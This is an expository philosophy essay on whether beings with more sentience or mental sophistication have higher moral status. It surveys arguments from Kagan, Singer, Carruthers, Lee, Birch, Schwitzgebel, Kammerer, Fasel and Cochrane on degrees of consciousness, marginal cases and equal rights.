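# Whether degrees of sentience or mental sophistication make some beings matter more than others

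## The argument from degrees of mind to degrees of value

Most people who think that animals matter morally also think that they matter less than humans do. Many would say this is because a typical human is self-aware, makes plans and understands that death is coming, while a mouse does little or none of this. Some would add that a human feels more than a mouse. The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan writes in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* that philosophers said almost nothing about such claims until about fifty years ago. Animal ethics is now a subdiscipline of its own, and one of its central disputes is whether differences of mind make some beings matter more than others.

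Suppose that a mouse and a human are in equally intense pain that will last equally long, and there is a single dose of painkiller that would work completely on either of them. Does it matter who gets it? Suppose instead that neither is in pain but both are drowning, and a rescuer can reach only one. Someone could hesitate over the painkiller but not over the rescue, which suggests that the two cases test different things.

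A being has moral standing if others ought to take account of it for its own sake, and it either has standing or doesn't. A car has none, so someone who wrecks a car may wrong the owner but can't wrong the car. If a mouse has standing, its moral status is the weight its interests carry, which determines how much its pain counts beside an equal human pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* compares standing to showing up on a radar screen, with the strength of the signal a separate matter. (Writers use these labels differently, and many say "moral status" for standing too.) How much the mouse's life is worth is a further question, because one being's life can hold more of what makes living good than another's, however much weight their interests carry.

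One being's life can be worth more than another's without that being having a higher moral status. DeGrazia and Millum, in *Moral Status*, compare a typical adult human with a healthy cat. An early death would deprive the cat of whatever good its life still held. It would ordinarily deprive the human of more, because the human loses relationships and unfinished projects as well as enjoyments, and has much deeper psychological ties to the future. They make the same point about confinement to one house, which cuts a person off from more than it cuts off a cat. The human has more to lose in both cases, but that does not give the human a higher status. Jaworska and Tannenbaum, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, warn more generally against inferring status from the strength of a moral reason. It may be worse for a parent to kill their own child than a stranger's,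 for example, even though the two children have the same status. So the drowning case is weak evidence about status, however confident people are about whom to save. The painkiller case is a better test because it holds fixed what each stands to gain.

### The argument in steps

The argument usually starts from sentience or from mental sophistication, and "sentience" has two senses. *Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022) explains the broad sense as the capacity for any subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature. The narrow sense is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, comfort, anxiety or joy. A creature that saw colours and heard sounds but never enjoyed or minded anything would be sentient only in the broad sense. Ethics mostly needs the narrow sense, since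 it is hard to see how things could go well or badly for a creature, from its own point of view, if nothing ever felt good or bad to it.

Mental sophistication covers capacities such as self-awareness, planning, reasoning and complex emotion. Sentient beings vary widely in these capacities, and a being that has them only to a very small degree may still suffer badly.

The popular thought about humans and mice then becomes an argument with four steps:

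1. Some capacity, such as sentience or mental sophistication, gives beings their moral value.
2. That capacity comes in degrees, so that some beings have more of it than others.
3. A being's moral value varies with how much of the capacity it has.
4. Therefore some beings matter more than others.

Kagan defends the conclusion with only two premises. The first is that the features that underlie moral standing come in degrees. The second is that "absent some special explanation" we should expect those who have more of these features to count for more. The second premise is weaker than step 3 above, because it sets up a presumption that a good enough reason could defeat. Anyone who thinks that value stays level as capacity rises has the burden of giving such a reason.

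The argument doesn't mention humans, so concluding that humans outrank mice requires the further premise that humans have more of the relevant capacity. That is obvious for planning and reasoning, at least in typical adults, but not at all obvious for the capacity to feel pain. The capacity also has to stay the same from step 1 to step 3. Someone who says that the mouse has standing because it can suffer, but that the human outranks it because the human can plan, has changed the capacity and needs a separate reason for thinking that planning adds to the value of a being whose standing came from feeling.

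The argument is most open to objection at steps 2 and 3. One objection to step 2 is that sentience has no degrees. On this view, a creature either feels something good or bad or it doesn't, and people who call some beings "more sentient" are really talking about what those beings feel, how much they feel, or how clever they are. This objection doesn't apply to the version of the argument that starts from mental sophistication, which plainly varies.

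One can reject step 3 by accepting that minds differ in degree but denying that value differs with them. Many entitlements depend on a threshold. Citizens must reach a certain age to vote, for example, but a sixty-year-old has no more of a vote than a thirty-year-old. It is an open question whether moral status could work like this or whether equal status above a threshold would be arbitrary, but differences in degree of mind do not logically entail differences in value.

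A more radical objection challenges the word "more" in both steps. Saying that one subject has more capacity for feeling than another, or a larger pain, is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that places different subjects' experiences on a common scale. If no such scale exists, the argument can't rank beings by how much they feel. But the painkiller case would also fail, because it supposes that a mouse's pain and a human's pain are equal. So the objection applies to people who want to count equal pains equally as well as to those who want to rank the sufferers.

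### Equal status and unequal status

If "matter more" in step 4 refers to moral status, the conclusion is what Kagan calls the hierarchical view, on which some beings have higher moral status than others and equal interests can therefore count unequally. On this view, the human could have a stronger claim to the painkiller even though the mouse's pain is just as bad for the mouse as the human's is for the human. Kagan calls the rival view unitarianism. It holds that every being with moral standing has the same status and that equal interests count equally. Neither label fits someone who denies that animals have moral standing.

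Unitarians can hold different moral theories. One might be a utilitarian who wants the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Another might believe that it is wrong to harm the innocent, including innocent animals, even when harming them would do more good. Hierarchical views also vary. DeGrazia and Millum, who reject them, describe one with two levels, in which persons rank above all other sentient beings. They also describe a sliding scale, on which status rises with psychological complexity from the simplest sentient creatures, perhaps crustaceans, and levels off at persons. But persons also differ in psychological complexity, so anyone who accepts this scale has given up step 3 for persons and has to explain why it still holds for other beings. Timmer adds that status could vary in how weighty the reasons are to protect a being's interests and rights, or in which of its interests and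 rights count at all.

A unitarian can accept step 4 if it means only that some lives are worth more than others to those who live them, or that some beings can gain and lose more. Much of the apparent disagreement about the argument is about what "matter more" means.

### Equal consideration of interests

The best-known unitarian principle is Peter Singer's equal consideration of interests, which weighs an interest by its size, whoever has it. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1986) begins with equality among humans. He argues that humans differ in intelligence, moral capacity and anything else one might measure, so people would have to give up the demand for equality if it depended on humans being the same. He concludes that equality is a prescription about how to treat people, and that a difference in ability doesn't by itself justify giving one person's interests more consideration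 than another's. He then asks how greater intelligence could entitle humans to use animals if it doesn't entitle one human to use another.

The only limit he allows is sentience. Kicking a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because a stone can't suffer and has no interests. A mouse does have an interest in not being tormented, and its suffering counts as much as similar suffering in any other being, as far as rough comparisons are possible.

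Equal consideration allows very unequal treatment and often requires it. A pig can't vote, so Singer thinks it makes no sense to talk of a pig's right to vote. The same blow can also do different amounts of harm. Carruthers, in *Utilitarianism and Animal Suffering*, reports Singer's example of a hard slap, which probably hurts a thick-skinned horse less than it would hurt a human baby. Some heavier blow would hurt the horse as much, and under the principle that blow counts as much as the slap to the baby. Carruthers suggests that an observer could identify this blow by watching how hard the horse tries to get away, or how much of the pain it would put up with to reach water when dehydrated.

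Mental sophistication matters in the same way, by changing how much is at stake. If a cosmetics firm seized people at random for painful eye tests, the victims would suffer during the tests much as laboratory rabbits do, but everyone would also live in dread of being next, and the victims would remember the tests afterwards. According to Carruthers, Singer concedes that if somebody must run such tests, it is better to run them on rabbits. This is because there is less suffering in total when the victim can't dread what is coming, not because the rabbit's pain counts for less.

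The wording of the principle of equal consideration of interests doesn't by itself rule out a hierarchy. Elmore, reviewing Kagan's book on the subject, points out that one can read it as requiring us to treat interests alike when they are alike in every morally relevant respect, and count whose interest it is as one of those respects. A hierarchical theorist could accept equal consideration on that reading. Singer is a unitarian because he also claims that the owner of an interest never affects its weight.

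Carruthers tries to show that Singer's principle has an unacceptable implication. In his example, a sadist is perpetually torturing a human and several dogs or monkeys, and a rescuer has time to free only one of them. Carruthers stipulates that they all suffer equally, that the torture leaves them unable to think about anything else, and that the human is old and has no longer to live than the animals. Singer's principle implies that the rescuer may choose at random. Carruthers thinks this is so plainly wrong that we should reject any moral theory that implies it.

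Many readers will share the intuition, but it does little to support the argument from degrees of mind. Carruthers then imagines that the human prisoner has an intellectual disability that rules out all but the simplest pleasures, and finds that his intuition doesn't change. So the intuition doesn't seem to depend on the sophistication of the prisoner's mind. DeGrazia and Millum also give a reason to distrust majority verdicts of this sort. Humans have a stake in the case they are judging, and they have a long record of discounting those who seem unlike them. This makes the verdict weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that the verdict is mistaken.

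Carruthers's deeper objection is that what counts as "relevant" depends on one's standpoint. Someone with a large bet on a tennis match and someone who just likes good tennis will disagree about whether it is relevant who wins. He argues that intelligence is morally irrelevant from the standpoint of an impartial observer who sympathises equally with every sufferer. It is relevant under contractualism, the theory that moral rules are the ones that rational agents could not reasonably reject, because only rational agents can take part. If he is right, Singer's principle depends on a prior choice of moral standpoint, and a contractualist need not extend it to animals. Even so, contractualism doesn't support step 3. Carruthers expects rational agents to reject any rule that gave less weight to the interests of the less intelligent among them.

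### Humans with similar capacities

Carruthers imagines doctors who are short of kidney dialysis machines, so they give their patients intelligence tests and treat only those who score above a certain mark. Nearly everyone would be appalled. The example shows the most persistent difficulty for any ranking by capacity, which is that humans differ in capacity too.

If beings matter more the more they have of some capacity, such as reasoning or self-awareness, the typical adult human ranks above a pig, but some other humans may rank level with the pig or lower. Infants have less of such capacities than many adult animals do, and so do some people with severe and permanent brain damage. This is traditionally called the argument from marginal cases, a label that many philosophers now regret. Singer turns it into a test for researchers who experiment on animals, asking whether they would perform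 the same experiment on an orphaned human infant. (He specifies an orphan to leave aside the feelings of parents.) If they would not, he says, their readiness to use an adult ape or cat is simple discrimination, since the animal is more aware of what is happening to it and, as far as anyone can tell, at least as sensitive to pain.

One reply appeals to the infant's potential to develop capacities the cat will never have. Singer answers that a fetus has the same potential, so anyone who relies on this reply would also have to oppose abortion. Some people would accept that. But the reply doesn't cover people whose impairments are permanent and date from birth, as Jaworska and Tannenbaum observe.

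Another reply is that a human who cannot reason still belongs to a species whose members typically can. DeGrazia and Millum object that each human is also a primate, a mammal and a vertebrate, and that it is arbitrary to pick out the species as the kind that confers status. The philosopher Stanley Benn, whom Singer discusses at length, had a subtler version. He thought that rationality is the human norm, so a human who lacks it has a deficiency, while a dog that cannot reason does not. Exploiting a deficiency, he argued, is unfair in much the same way as stealing from a blind man. Singer replies that neither the human nor the dog is responsible for its mental level, and asks why it should be unfair to take advantage of an isolated defect but fair to take advantage of a more general limitation. Benn seems right that a disability can be a misfortune in a way that being a dog is not, and a misfortune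 may well call for extra help, but it is harder to see how it could make a pain of a given size matter more.

The comparison doesn't prove that a pig and a human have equal status, because one can accept the ranking and conclude that some humans have a lower status than others, as Kagan does with qualifications. One can also look for a basis for human equality other than individual capacities. But it seems that nobody can consistently hold both that status follows individual capacity and that all humans share one status above every other animal. Jaworska and Tannenbaum survey attempts to give infants and cognitively impaired humans full status without giving it to most animals, and conclude that none has fully succeeded.

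Switching from intelligence to sentience doesn't avoid the problem either. Singer lists the capacity to experience pleasure and pain among the ways humans differ. If those differences are degrees of sentience, step 3 would rank ordinary adults by how keenly they can feel, and hardly anyone believes that. A unitarian can say that the keener pain counts for more because it is a larger pain, while the person who feels it has the same status as everyone else.

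## Whether sentience comes in degrees

Mental sophistication varies as step 2 of the argument requires, but it is less clear what people mean when they call a human more sentient than a mouse. They might mean that the human's feelings are stronger, that the human has more kinds of feeling, or that the human is somehow more conscious overall. Philosophers have mostly studied the last of these, which concerns phenomenal consciousness and not only sentience. Their results still bear on sentience, since a creature can't have a painful experience without having an experience.

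### Degrees, steps and vague boundaries

People often picture consciousness as a light that is on inside some creatures and off inside others, and then wonder whether the light has a dimmer switch. The philosopher Andrew Lee (2020), in *Does sentience come in degrees?*, finds three separate questions in this picture:

1. Is phenomenal consciousness all-or-nothing, or are some creatures more conscious than others?
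2. If it comes in degrees, do the degrees run continuously or in steps?
3. Is the concept vague, so that for some creatures there is no fact about whether they are conscious?

Proving that consciousness increases in jumps would not prove that it is all-or-nothing, because all-or-nothing consciousness would have only two levels, present and absent. A dimmer switch that clicks through ten settings still gives degrees of light, just as one that turns smoothly does.

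Vagueness is also independent of degrees. "Tall" and "scientist" are both vague, since each has borderline cases, such as people of middling height and people on the edges of research. Yet one person can be taller than another, while nobody can be "more scientist" than another. In a later essay in *The Light & the Room*, Lee adds that mass comes in degrees without being vague, since some things have more mass than others but everything either has mass or has none.

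A slightly conscious creature is definitely conscious, so slight consciousness is different from borderline consciousness. If a shrimp is a borderline case, meaning that there is no fact about whether it is conscious, then it would be a mistake to call it slightly conscious. Not knowing whether a creature is conscious is different from both. Doctors may be unable to tell whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, but there can still be a fact about it, and the patient may be having vivid experiences.

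### The case against degrees

The variation among experiences is the easiest argument that sentience comes in degrees, but it does not by itself show that. Lee lists differences of degree in the intensity, duration, complexity and precision of experiences, in the number of different experiences a creature can have, and in how available the information in an experience is for thinking. Trees also vary in height, age and number of leaves, but no tree is more of a tree than another. Similarly, someone with a raging toothache is in more pain than someone with a mild one, but is not obviously more conscious. In 2020, Lee advised discussing intensity or complexity directly and avoiding the phrase "degrees of sentience", at least until its meaning was clearer.

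Taking that advice makes the argument about moral value easier to assess. If "more sentient" means able to feel stronger pains, the claim is about how much a creature stands to lose, which a unitarian can accept. (Whether pain is more intense in some species is a question about capacity for welfare.) Lee does say it is obvious that the *capacity* for phenomenal consciousness comes in degrees. Sentience is itself a capacity, but this isn't enough for step 2. One crane can have a greater capacity than another because it lifts heavier loads, lifts them higher or runs for more hours a day. Calling one creature's capacity for feeling greater leaves open what it can feel, how strongly and how often, and these can vary independently.

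The amount in a mind also seems to be a poor measure of how conscious it is. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee separates two things that people call consciousness. One is whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, which he compares to the light. The other is the particular way it feels to be that creature, which he compares to the whole lit room. Two rooms can have the same lighting and very different furniture. If the size of the room measured how conscious a creature was, a large room with the lights off would stand for a creature with a good deal of consciousness and no experiences, which makes no sense. The same objection applies to using mental sophistication as a measure of consciousness, at least if a system could do a lot of complicated processing without feeling anything.

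Other arguments against degrees rest on the observation, for which Lee cites Jonathan Simon's *Vagueness and zombies* (2017), that even the faintest experience is still an experience. If there is barely something it feels like to be a certain creature, that creature is conscious. This seems right, but it is compatible with sentience coming in degrees, just as a speck of dust definitely has mass even though a planet has more. The observation does count against borderline cases of consciousness, which were Simon's target.

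Carruthers goes further in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, saying that it makes no sense to talk of degrees of phenomenal consciousness or of partial phenomenal consciousness. He allows that a whole creature can be barely awake, and that a patient slipping under anaesthetic may hear only an indistinct mumble of voices. Still, he says, it is definitely like something to be barely awake or to hear the mumble. His examples show that the drowsy patient is conscious, but not that the patient is *as conscious as* an alert one, which is what an opponent of degrees needs to show.

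Carruthers has a better argument, which draws on neuroscience. He accepts global workspace theory, on which a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts its content to many other systems at once, including those for reasoning and report. In humans, he says, neural activity either reaches the threshold for this broadcast or it doesn't, with a sharp step between the two. If that is correct, no human mental state is half conscious. But the sharp step concerns single states in human brains, and it leaves open whether one species could broadcast more widely than another. Carruthers thinks that animal minds resemble ours to varying extents, but he does not call this variation in how conscious they are.

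Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen object on different grounds in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016). Doctors and neuroscientists commonly speak of levels of consciousness, with coma near the bottom and alert wakefulness at the top. Bayne and his colleagues argue that no single scale orders all the states in between, because these states differ in several respects at once. A dreamer, for example, may have vivid experiences but little ability to reason about them, while a lightly sedated patient may have duller experiences but still answer a question sensibly. Bayne and his colleagues accept that consciousness varies greatly and deny only that this variation amounts to a single level. Their objection is a more serious problem for ranking species than any concern about faint experiences.

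### The case for degrees

In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee (2023) argued that the best-known objections to degrees of consciousness fail and that most theories of consciousness imply that it comes in degrees. Whether it does, he says, depends on which theory is true. This only partly reverses his position from 2020, when he advised people to avoid the phrase but also said that the answer depended on unresolved questions about how experience is structured. By 2023 he had an analysis of what a degree of consciousness would be, so the phrase was no longer too obscure to use.

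According to *The Light & the Room*, being more conscious means having more of whatever consciousness is. To apply this to a theory, one finds the property that makes a creature conscious at all, according to that theory, and asks whether one creature can have more of it than another. If *d* is a creature's degree of consciousness, the creature should be conscious exactly when *d* is greater than zero, and one creature should be more conscious than another exactly when its *d* is larger. Intensity of pain fails this test because someone who is looking at a blue wall and feeling no pain is still conscious.

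According to integrated information theory, consciousness is integrated information, which is roughly the information a system has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately. This is a quantity, so if the theory is true, a creature with more integrated information is more conscious.

Global workspace theory is harder to apply. Lee compares the workspace to the light and its contents to the rest of the room, so a creature would not be more conscious just because its workspace held more at one time. It would need *more of a workspace*, which most naturally means one that broadcasts more widely. Content that reaches memory, reasoning and planning is more widely available than content that reaches memory alone. People who accept the theory could still disagree about degrees. Those who define consciousness as wide availability can accept them, while those who define it as crossing the threshold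 for broadcast can deny that one state over the threshold is more conscious than another.

Even if consciousness comes in degrees in this sense, it isn't clear that those degrees support the argument from degrees of mind. Integrated information theory notoriously implies that a suitably wired network of simple components could have more integrated information than a human brain. If moral value rose with integrated information, the network would matter more than a person, and few people who believe that humans outrank mice would accept that conclusion.

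More consciousness doesn't seem to mean worse pain, either. On the version of global workspace theory that allows degrees, a faint twinge could reach ten systems in one animal while agony reached only five in another, and the agony would still seem worse. A defender of step 3 could answer that a pain that reaches more systems is worse because it disrupts more of the sufferer's mind. That may be true, but then the disruption can count directly as part of how bad the pain is, without a ranking of the creatures that feel it.

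Some philosophers doubt that the question of who is more conscious makes sense. The doubt has some basis in language, since "there is something it is like to be a bat" is an acceptable sentence, but "there is more something it is like to be a dog than to be a bat" is hardly acceptable. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, argue that the question does make sense, because "conscious" in the phenomenal sense sometimes works as what linguists call a minimal-standard gradable adjective. "Wet" is one such adjective, since any water at all on a table makes it wet, but one table can be wetter than another. "Full" works differently, because a half-full glass isn't full.

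If "conscious" works like "wet", the faintest experience is enough for consciousness, but some creatures can still be more conscious than others. Simon's observation would then be compatible with degrees of consciousness. This doesn't show that there are any degrees, because a comparison can be meaningful even when there is no real difference, as when people say that one house is more haunted than another.

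### Several dimensions and no agreed total

The scientific study of animal minds has moved away from a single ladder. Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton, in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), propose five dimensions on which species can differ:

- perceptual richness, or how finely an animal discriminates what it senses;
- evaluative richness, or how varied and finely graded its good and bad feelings are;
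- integration at a time, or how far its experiences at one moment form a single unified whole;
- integration across time, or how far its experience connects past, present and future;
- selfhood, or how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world around it.

On their approach, each species has its own profile, and no single scale ranks species as more or less conscious. Veit (2025), in *Animal consciousness*, similarly treats human consciousness as one special case of a larger phenomenon with many dimensions. The octopus is one example of why a single scale looks unsuitable. According to Veit, each arm of an octopus has more neurons than a bee's whole brain, and some researchers have suggested that each arm might have its own stream of experience. If so, it is hard to say whether an octopus should rank above a mammal for having more streams of experience or below one for having a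 divided mind.

An example shows what it would take to turn profiles into a ranking. Suppose researchers could somehow score two animals from 0 to 10 on each of the five dimensions.

| Dimension | Animal A | Animal B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | 9 | 4 |
| Evaluative richness | 4 | 7 |
| Integration at a time | 3 | 8 |
| Integration across time | 6 | 3 |
| Selfhood | 3 | 2 |
| Total, equal weights | 25 | 24 |
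| Total, evaluative richness counted twice | 29 | 31 |

Animal A has sharper senses, a better grip on past and future, and a slightly greater sense of self. Animal B has a wider range of feelings (evaluative richness) and a more unified experience. If all five traits are weighted equally, A scores one point higher. If evaluative richness counts twice, B scores two points higher, although neither animal has changed.

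Equal weights aren't neutral, either. Using them treats one point of perceptual richness as worth one point of selfhood, and the size of a point depends on how the researchers designed each scale. If they had compressed the upper end of the perceptual scale so that A scored 7 instead of 9, A's total would fall to 23 and B would lead even with equal weights. More experiments could correct the scores, but it is hard to see what experiment could establish how much a point on one dimension should count relative to a point on another.

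Two animals can be ranked without weights when one scores at least as high as the other on every dimension and higher on at least one. This may be true of some pairs of species. It may not be true of humans and mice, even though humans are far ahead on some dimensions, because many animals have some senses that are keener than ours. If a mouse can distinguish smells more finely than a human can, anyone who ranks the human higher overall has already decided how much weight to give smell.

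Lee points out that a property can have several dimensions and still come in degrees. Size, health and athleticism all have several dimensions, and people still compare them. Similarly, two lights that differ in both intensity and aperture can be compared by how much illumination they give overall. But physics explains how intensity and aperture combine to produce illumination, and nobody has a comparable theory for consciousness. Consciousness seems more like athleticism. An Olympic champion is more athletic than someone who never exercises, but comparing a sprinter with a weightlifter requires some convention, such as the points table that decathlon officials chose to convert running times and jumping distances into a common score.

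Lee's distinction between the light and the room also suggests that the two sides may partly be talking about different things. The five dimensions mostly describe what an animal's experience is like, which belongs to the room. A future theory might identify the light, show that only one or two dimensions affect its brightness, and so provide weights. Until then, anyone ranking whole profiles needs to get the weights from somewhere else.

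A defender of the argument might base the weights on ethics and give evaluative richness the most weight, because feelings matter more than eyesight. That is a reasonable ethical view, but step 2 was supposed to state a fact about minds, from which step 3 would derive a difference in value. If the ranking of minds already depends on an ethical judgement about which features are valuable, the difference in value doesn't follow from the facts about minds alone, and it would be more direct to defend that judgement.

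Some writers want degrees of sentience for practical reasons. In *Degrees of sentience?*, Birch (2018) considers zebrafish larvae, which laboratories can use in place of adult fish. One reasonable reaction is that the larvae deserve some protection if they are sentient. Another is that experimenters should prefer them to adults, even if the larvae are capable of nociception (detecting harmful stimuli, with or without feeling). Birch thinks that one can reconcile these reactions only by protecting animals in proportion to their degree of sentience. But it may be simpler to reconcile them by appealing to probability. If larvae are less *likely* than adults to be sentient, that is a reason both to prefer using larvae and to take some care with them. Birch's proposal is also harder to carry out under the five-dimension framework he published two years later, because that framework has no single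 scale for measuring an animal's degree of sentience.

Veit (2022), in *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?*, argues against this appeal to likelihood. He was responding to a review that used several criteria to assign levels of confidence that crabs, shrimps and related animals are sentient. Veit suggests that instead of assigning medium confidence that penaeid shrimps are sentient, we should say that they have something like "quasi-sentience", and that the law could have graded levels of protection to match. He thinks sentience is a complex biological trait that varies in richness across the animal kingdom, so looking for the point where it switches on is likely to fail.

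Veit may be right about the biology, but it isn't safe to infer middling sentience from middling evidence. An animal can meet few criteria because few people have studied it. Veit also compares the criteria to the indicators doctors use for cancer, but doctors also use several signs to detect all-or-nothing conditions such as pregnancy. A woman with three signs of pregnancy is more likely to be pregnant than a woman with one, but she isn't more pregnant. To show that shrimps have a lesser form of sentience, researchers would need evidence about what shrimps feel, such as how many kinds of good and bad feeling they have. Veit does recommend studying what animals feel and the range of their feelings, as well as whether they feel anything.

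### Borderline cases and moral standing

If the atoms of someone's brain were removed one at a time until the skull was empty, the person would definitely be conscious at the start and definitely not at the end. If there are no borderline cases of consciousness, removing one particular atom must make the difference. Lee uses the example to show that denying borderline cases means accepting a sharp cutoff, which is rare in nature. Yet he also finds it hard, perhaps impossible, to conceive of a creature for which there is no fact about whether it feels anything. He compares this intuition to an older one about life. Before modern biology, some people found it obvious that everything is either alive or not, but viruses now look like borderline cases.

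In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that there are "gray zones" in which phenomenal consciousness is neither determinately present nor determinately absent. This goes beyond the claim that experiences can have vague contents, as when someone pictures a speckled hen without picturing any definite number of speckles. He reasons that unless everything is conscious or nothing is, there must be either a sharp line between conscious systems and the rest or a gray zone, and a sharp line is hard to believe in if consciousness is a natural phenomenon. Opponents object that nobody can imagine a borderline experience. Schwitzgebel thinks this is the wrong standard, because anyone who tries to imagine such a state from the inside will imagine a definite experience instead.

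Carruthers goes further and argues that there is no fact about whether other animals are phenomenally conscious. If consciousness is global broadcasting, then other animals have something more or less like it, with some species closer to us in one respect and some in another. But he thinks consciousness can't be partial, so he can't call these animals partly conscious. He argues that we each learn what "conscious" means from our own case, and nothing in that case settles how similar another creature's broadcasting must be to ours to count as conscious. We could stipulate a cut-off, but that would only be a decision about how to use the word. In reply to a commenter, he extends this conclusion to human infants, young children and some adults with brain damage.

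Carruthers holds that there is no fact about whether a monkey or a bee has experiences, and he insists that this doesn't matter at all. Once we know everything about how the animal's mind works, he says, there is nothing more to find out. Another commenter, Eric Thomson, objected that a theory is incomplete if it can't tell us whether a cat has experiences. Carruthers answered that this objection assumes experience is something beyond what science can describe from the outside. Readers who find it obvious that a crying baby feels something will probably side with Thomson. The issue matters a great deal to anyone who bases moral standing on experience, because on Carruthers's view there would be no fact about whether the baby had experiences.

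In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer thinks that we should therefore stop basing moral standing on experience. He complains that ethicists treat phenomenal consciousness as a "magic bullet" that separates creatures with special moral importance from all others, even though they disagree about what it is and how it does so. He compares this to the role the will of God once played, when people agreed that they had to obey it but disagreed about what it was.

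In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung sets out one of Kammerer's arguments. For a wide range of creatures, it is indeterminate whether they are phenomenally conscious. If moral standing depends on phenomenal consciousness, it is also indeterminate whether those creatures have standing. But for a wide range of creatures, it is determinate whether they have standing. Kammerer concludes that standing doesn't depend on phenomenal consciousness.

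The argument for widespread indeterminacy starts from materialism, the view that minds are just physical processes. Experiences don't seem to be physical processes when people introspect. If they are, introspection is partly misleading, and the word "consciousness" has to refer to whatever physical process best matches people's introspective reports. In humans this might be global broadcasting. A rabbit's brain does something similar, but rabbits presumably don't introspect, so no fact about the rabbit determines whether its broadcasting is similar enough to count as consciousness.

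One reply is that broadcasting might mark a real division in nature, so that the word refers to it wherever it occurs. Kammerer answers that there are too many such divisions. In humans, broadcasting always occurs together with the particular neural process that carries it out, and nothing in our use of the word determines which of the two it refers to. The choice matters for birds, whose brains are functionally complex but lack a cortex, and for any machine that has the broadcasting without the neurons.

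Those who hold that moral standing is always or nearly always determinate argue that ethics would otherwise become arbitrary. If there were no fact about whether a crab has standing, people could settle what they owe it by deciding how to use a word.

Dung replies that materialists need to accept only limited indeterminacy, which is compatible with the moral importance of phenomenal consciousness. He adds that indeterminacy in consciousness makes moral standing indeterminate only if standing depends on consciousness alone. Someone who thinks that other properties matter too could use them to decide the unclear cases. But he admits that consciousness would then play very little role if most of the disputed cases were unclear. Kammerer answers him in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

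The dispute seems to depend on how much indeterminacy there is. A little would be tolerable, since ethics already relies on vague distinctions. There may be no exact moment at which a dying person dies, but it still matters enormously whether someone is alive when we bury them. But if, for nearly every animal on a farm or in a laboratory, there were no fact about whether it is sentient, an ethics based on experience would give no guidance where people most want it. Basing ethics on something else might not help much. Kammerer prefers to start from what animals want, but it can be just as unclear whether a bee wants nectar or merely responds to it. He accepts that desires come in many grades and vary along several dimensions, so anyone who used them to rank animals would still have to decide how much weight to give each dimension.

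If there is no fact about whether a creature is conscious, we still have to decide how to treat it. According to Dung, Birch examined possible rules for such cases in 2022, and all of them are unsatisfactory. Some treat the borderline creature like one that definitely has moral standing, and others treat it like one that definitely lacks it. Giving a borderline crab's pain half the weight of a rabbit's might be a workable policy, but it would not reflect a fact that the crab feels half as much. If the crab is a borderline case, there is no fact about whether it feels anything, so there is also no fact about how much it feels.

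## Whether a capacity that varies can support equal status

Gary Francione, an American law professor and animal-rights theorist, noticed people on Facebook describing fish as "less sentient" than other animals. He replied in *If a Being is Sentient, They are Subjectively Aware* (2022) that sentience is a yes-or-no matter, so nobody should ask whether a fish has more or less of it than a chicken. He considers all sentient beings equal in that they have a moral right not to be used exclusively as a resource for others.

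Francione makes a factual claim and a moral claim here, and either could be true without the other. Even if sentience is strictly yes or no, status might depend on something else, such as the ability to plan, and then some sentient beings would rank above others. And if sentience varies as much as height does, every sentient being might still have the same right, just as voters of different ages each have one vote.

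The right would rule out fish farming, but it doesn't settle whether a rescuer should save a drowning human or a drowning dog. Francione adds that any sentient being has an interest in continuing to live. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Singer, that only rational and self-aware animals have this interest. Even if he is correct, a fish's interest in living might not be as large as a person's.

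Still, it would help egalitarians if sentience were all-or-nothing. If beings get their status from something they all have equally, egalitarians don't have to explain why differences in it don't matter.

### Fasel and Cochrane on goldfish and gorillas

In *More Equal than Others* (2024), Raffael Fasel, a legal scholar at Cambridge, looks for a way to give some animals legal rights without endangering equality among humans. He thinks theories that award rights according to individual capacities do endanger it, because people with less of the capacity could end up with weaker rights. He proposes awarding rights by species instead, so that courts wouldn't have to assess each animal's mind.

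Fasel examined the theory of the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, who gives equal basic rights to every sentient being. Fasel doubted that sentience is something a being simply has or lacks. He wrote that some kinds of sentience seem more elaborate than others, and that some may bring more intense sensations and stronger interests. If sentience is the basis of rights, a gorilla should then have weightier rights than a goldfish, and a human with a richer inner life weightier rights than a human with a poorer one.

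Cochrane first replied to Fasel online, in *In Defence of Sentient Rights* (2025), where he said that a dimmer switch is still either off or on. He argued that any creature that is even dimly sentient has a stake in its own life and a right to equal consideration. The switch does separate sentient creatures from non-sentient ones, but Fasel had asked why differences in degree among sentient creatures shouldn't matter.

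Cochrane gives a fuller answer in the article *In defence of sentient rights* (2026), where he separates the capacity to experience from the kinds of experience a creature has. A goldfish and a gorilla have enormously different experiences, and they also differ in what their interests are and how strong those interests are. A gorilla can probably look further ahead and make plans, so Cochrane thinks its interest in staying alive will often be stronger. But he says both animals have the capacity to experience, and neither has it more than the other.

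Fasel had anticipated this and made two points against it. One was that experiences differ so much that no "single currency" unites them, so he argued it is doubtful that the goldfish and the gorilla share one capacity. Cochrane replies that interests are such a currency. An octopus's experiences, however strange, can make its life go better or worse, just as a person's can.

This does give sentient beings something in common, but the comparison with currency is awkward for Cochrane, because if interests are a currency, it is natural to ask who has more of it. Zuolo (2019), in *Misadventures of Sentience*, uses having money as his example of a property that people can treat in either of two ways, by asking whether someone has any or by asking how much they have. Being a number, by contrast, does not come in degrees.

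Fasel's other point was that sentience, once present, can vary in intensity. Perhaps gorillas feel things more intensely than goldfish do. Cochrane doubts that this makes gorillas more sentient in the sense that matters, but his main reply is that it wouldn't matter if it did. A property can be relevant to a being's worth without variations in that property being relevant too, so a being's worth may depend only on whether it is sentient at all.

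He supports this with the philosopher George Sher's view that people are equals because each is a distinct subject with a private perspective on the world. A semi-conscious or very stupid person, Sher writes, "has no less complete a subjectivity than a hyper-alert, hyper-sophisticated genius". The semi-conscious person has duller experiences than the genius but is just as fully a subject.

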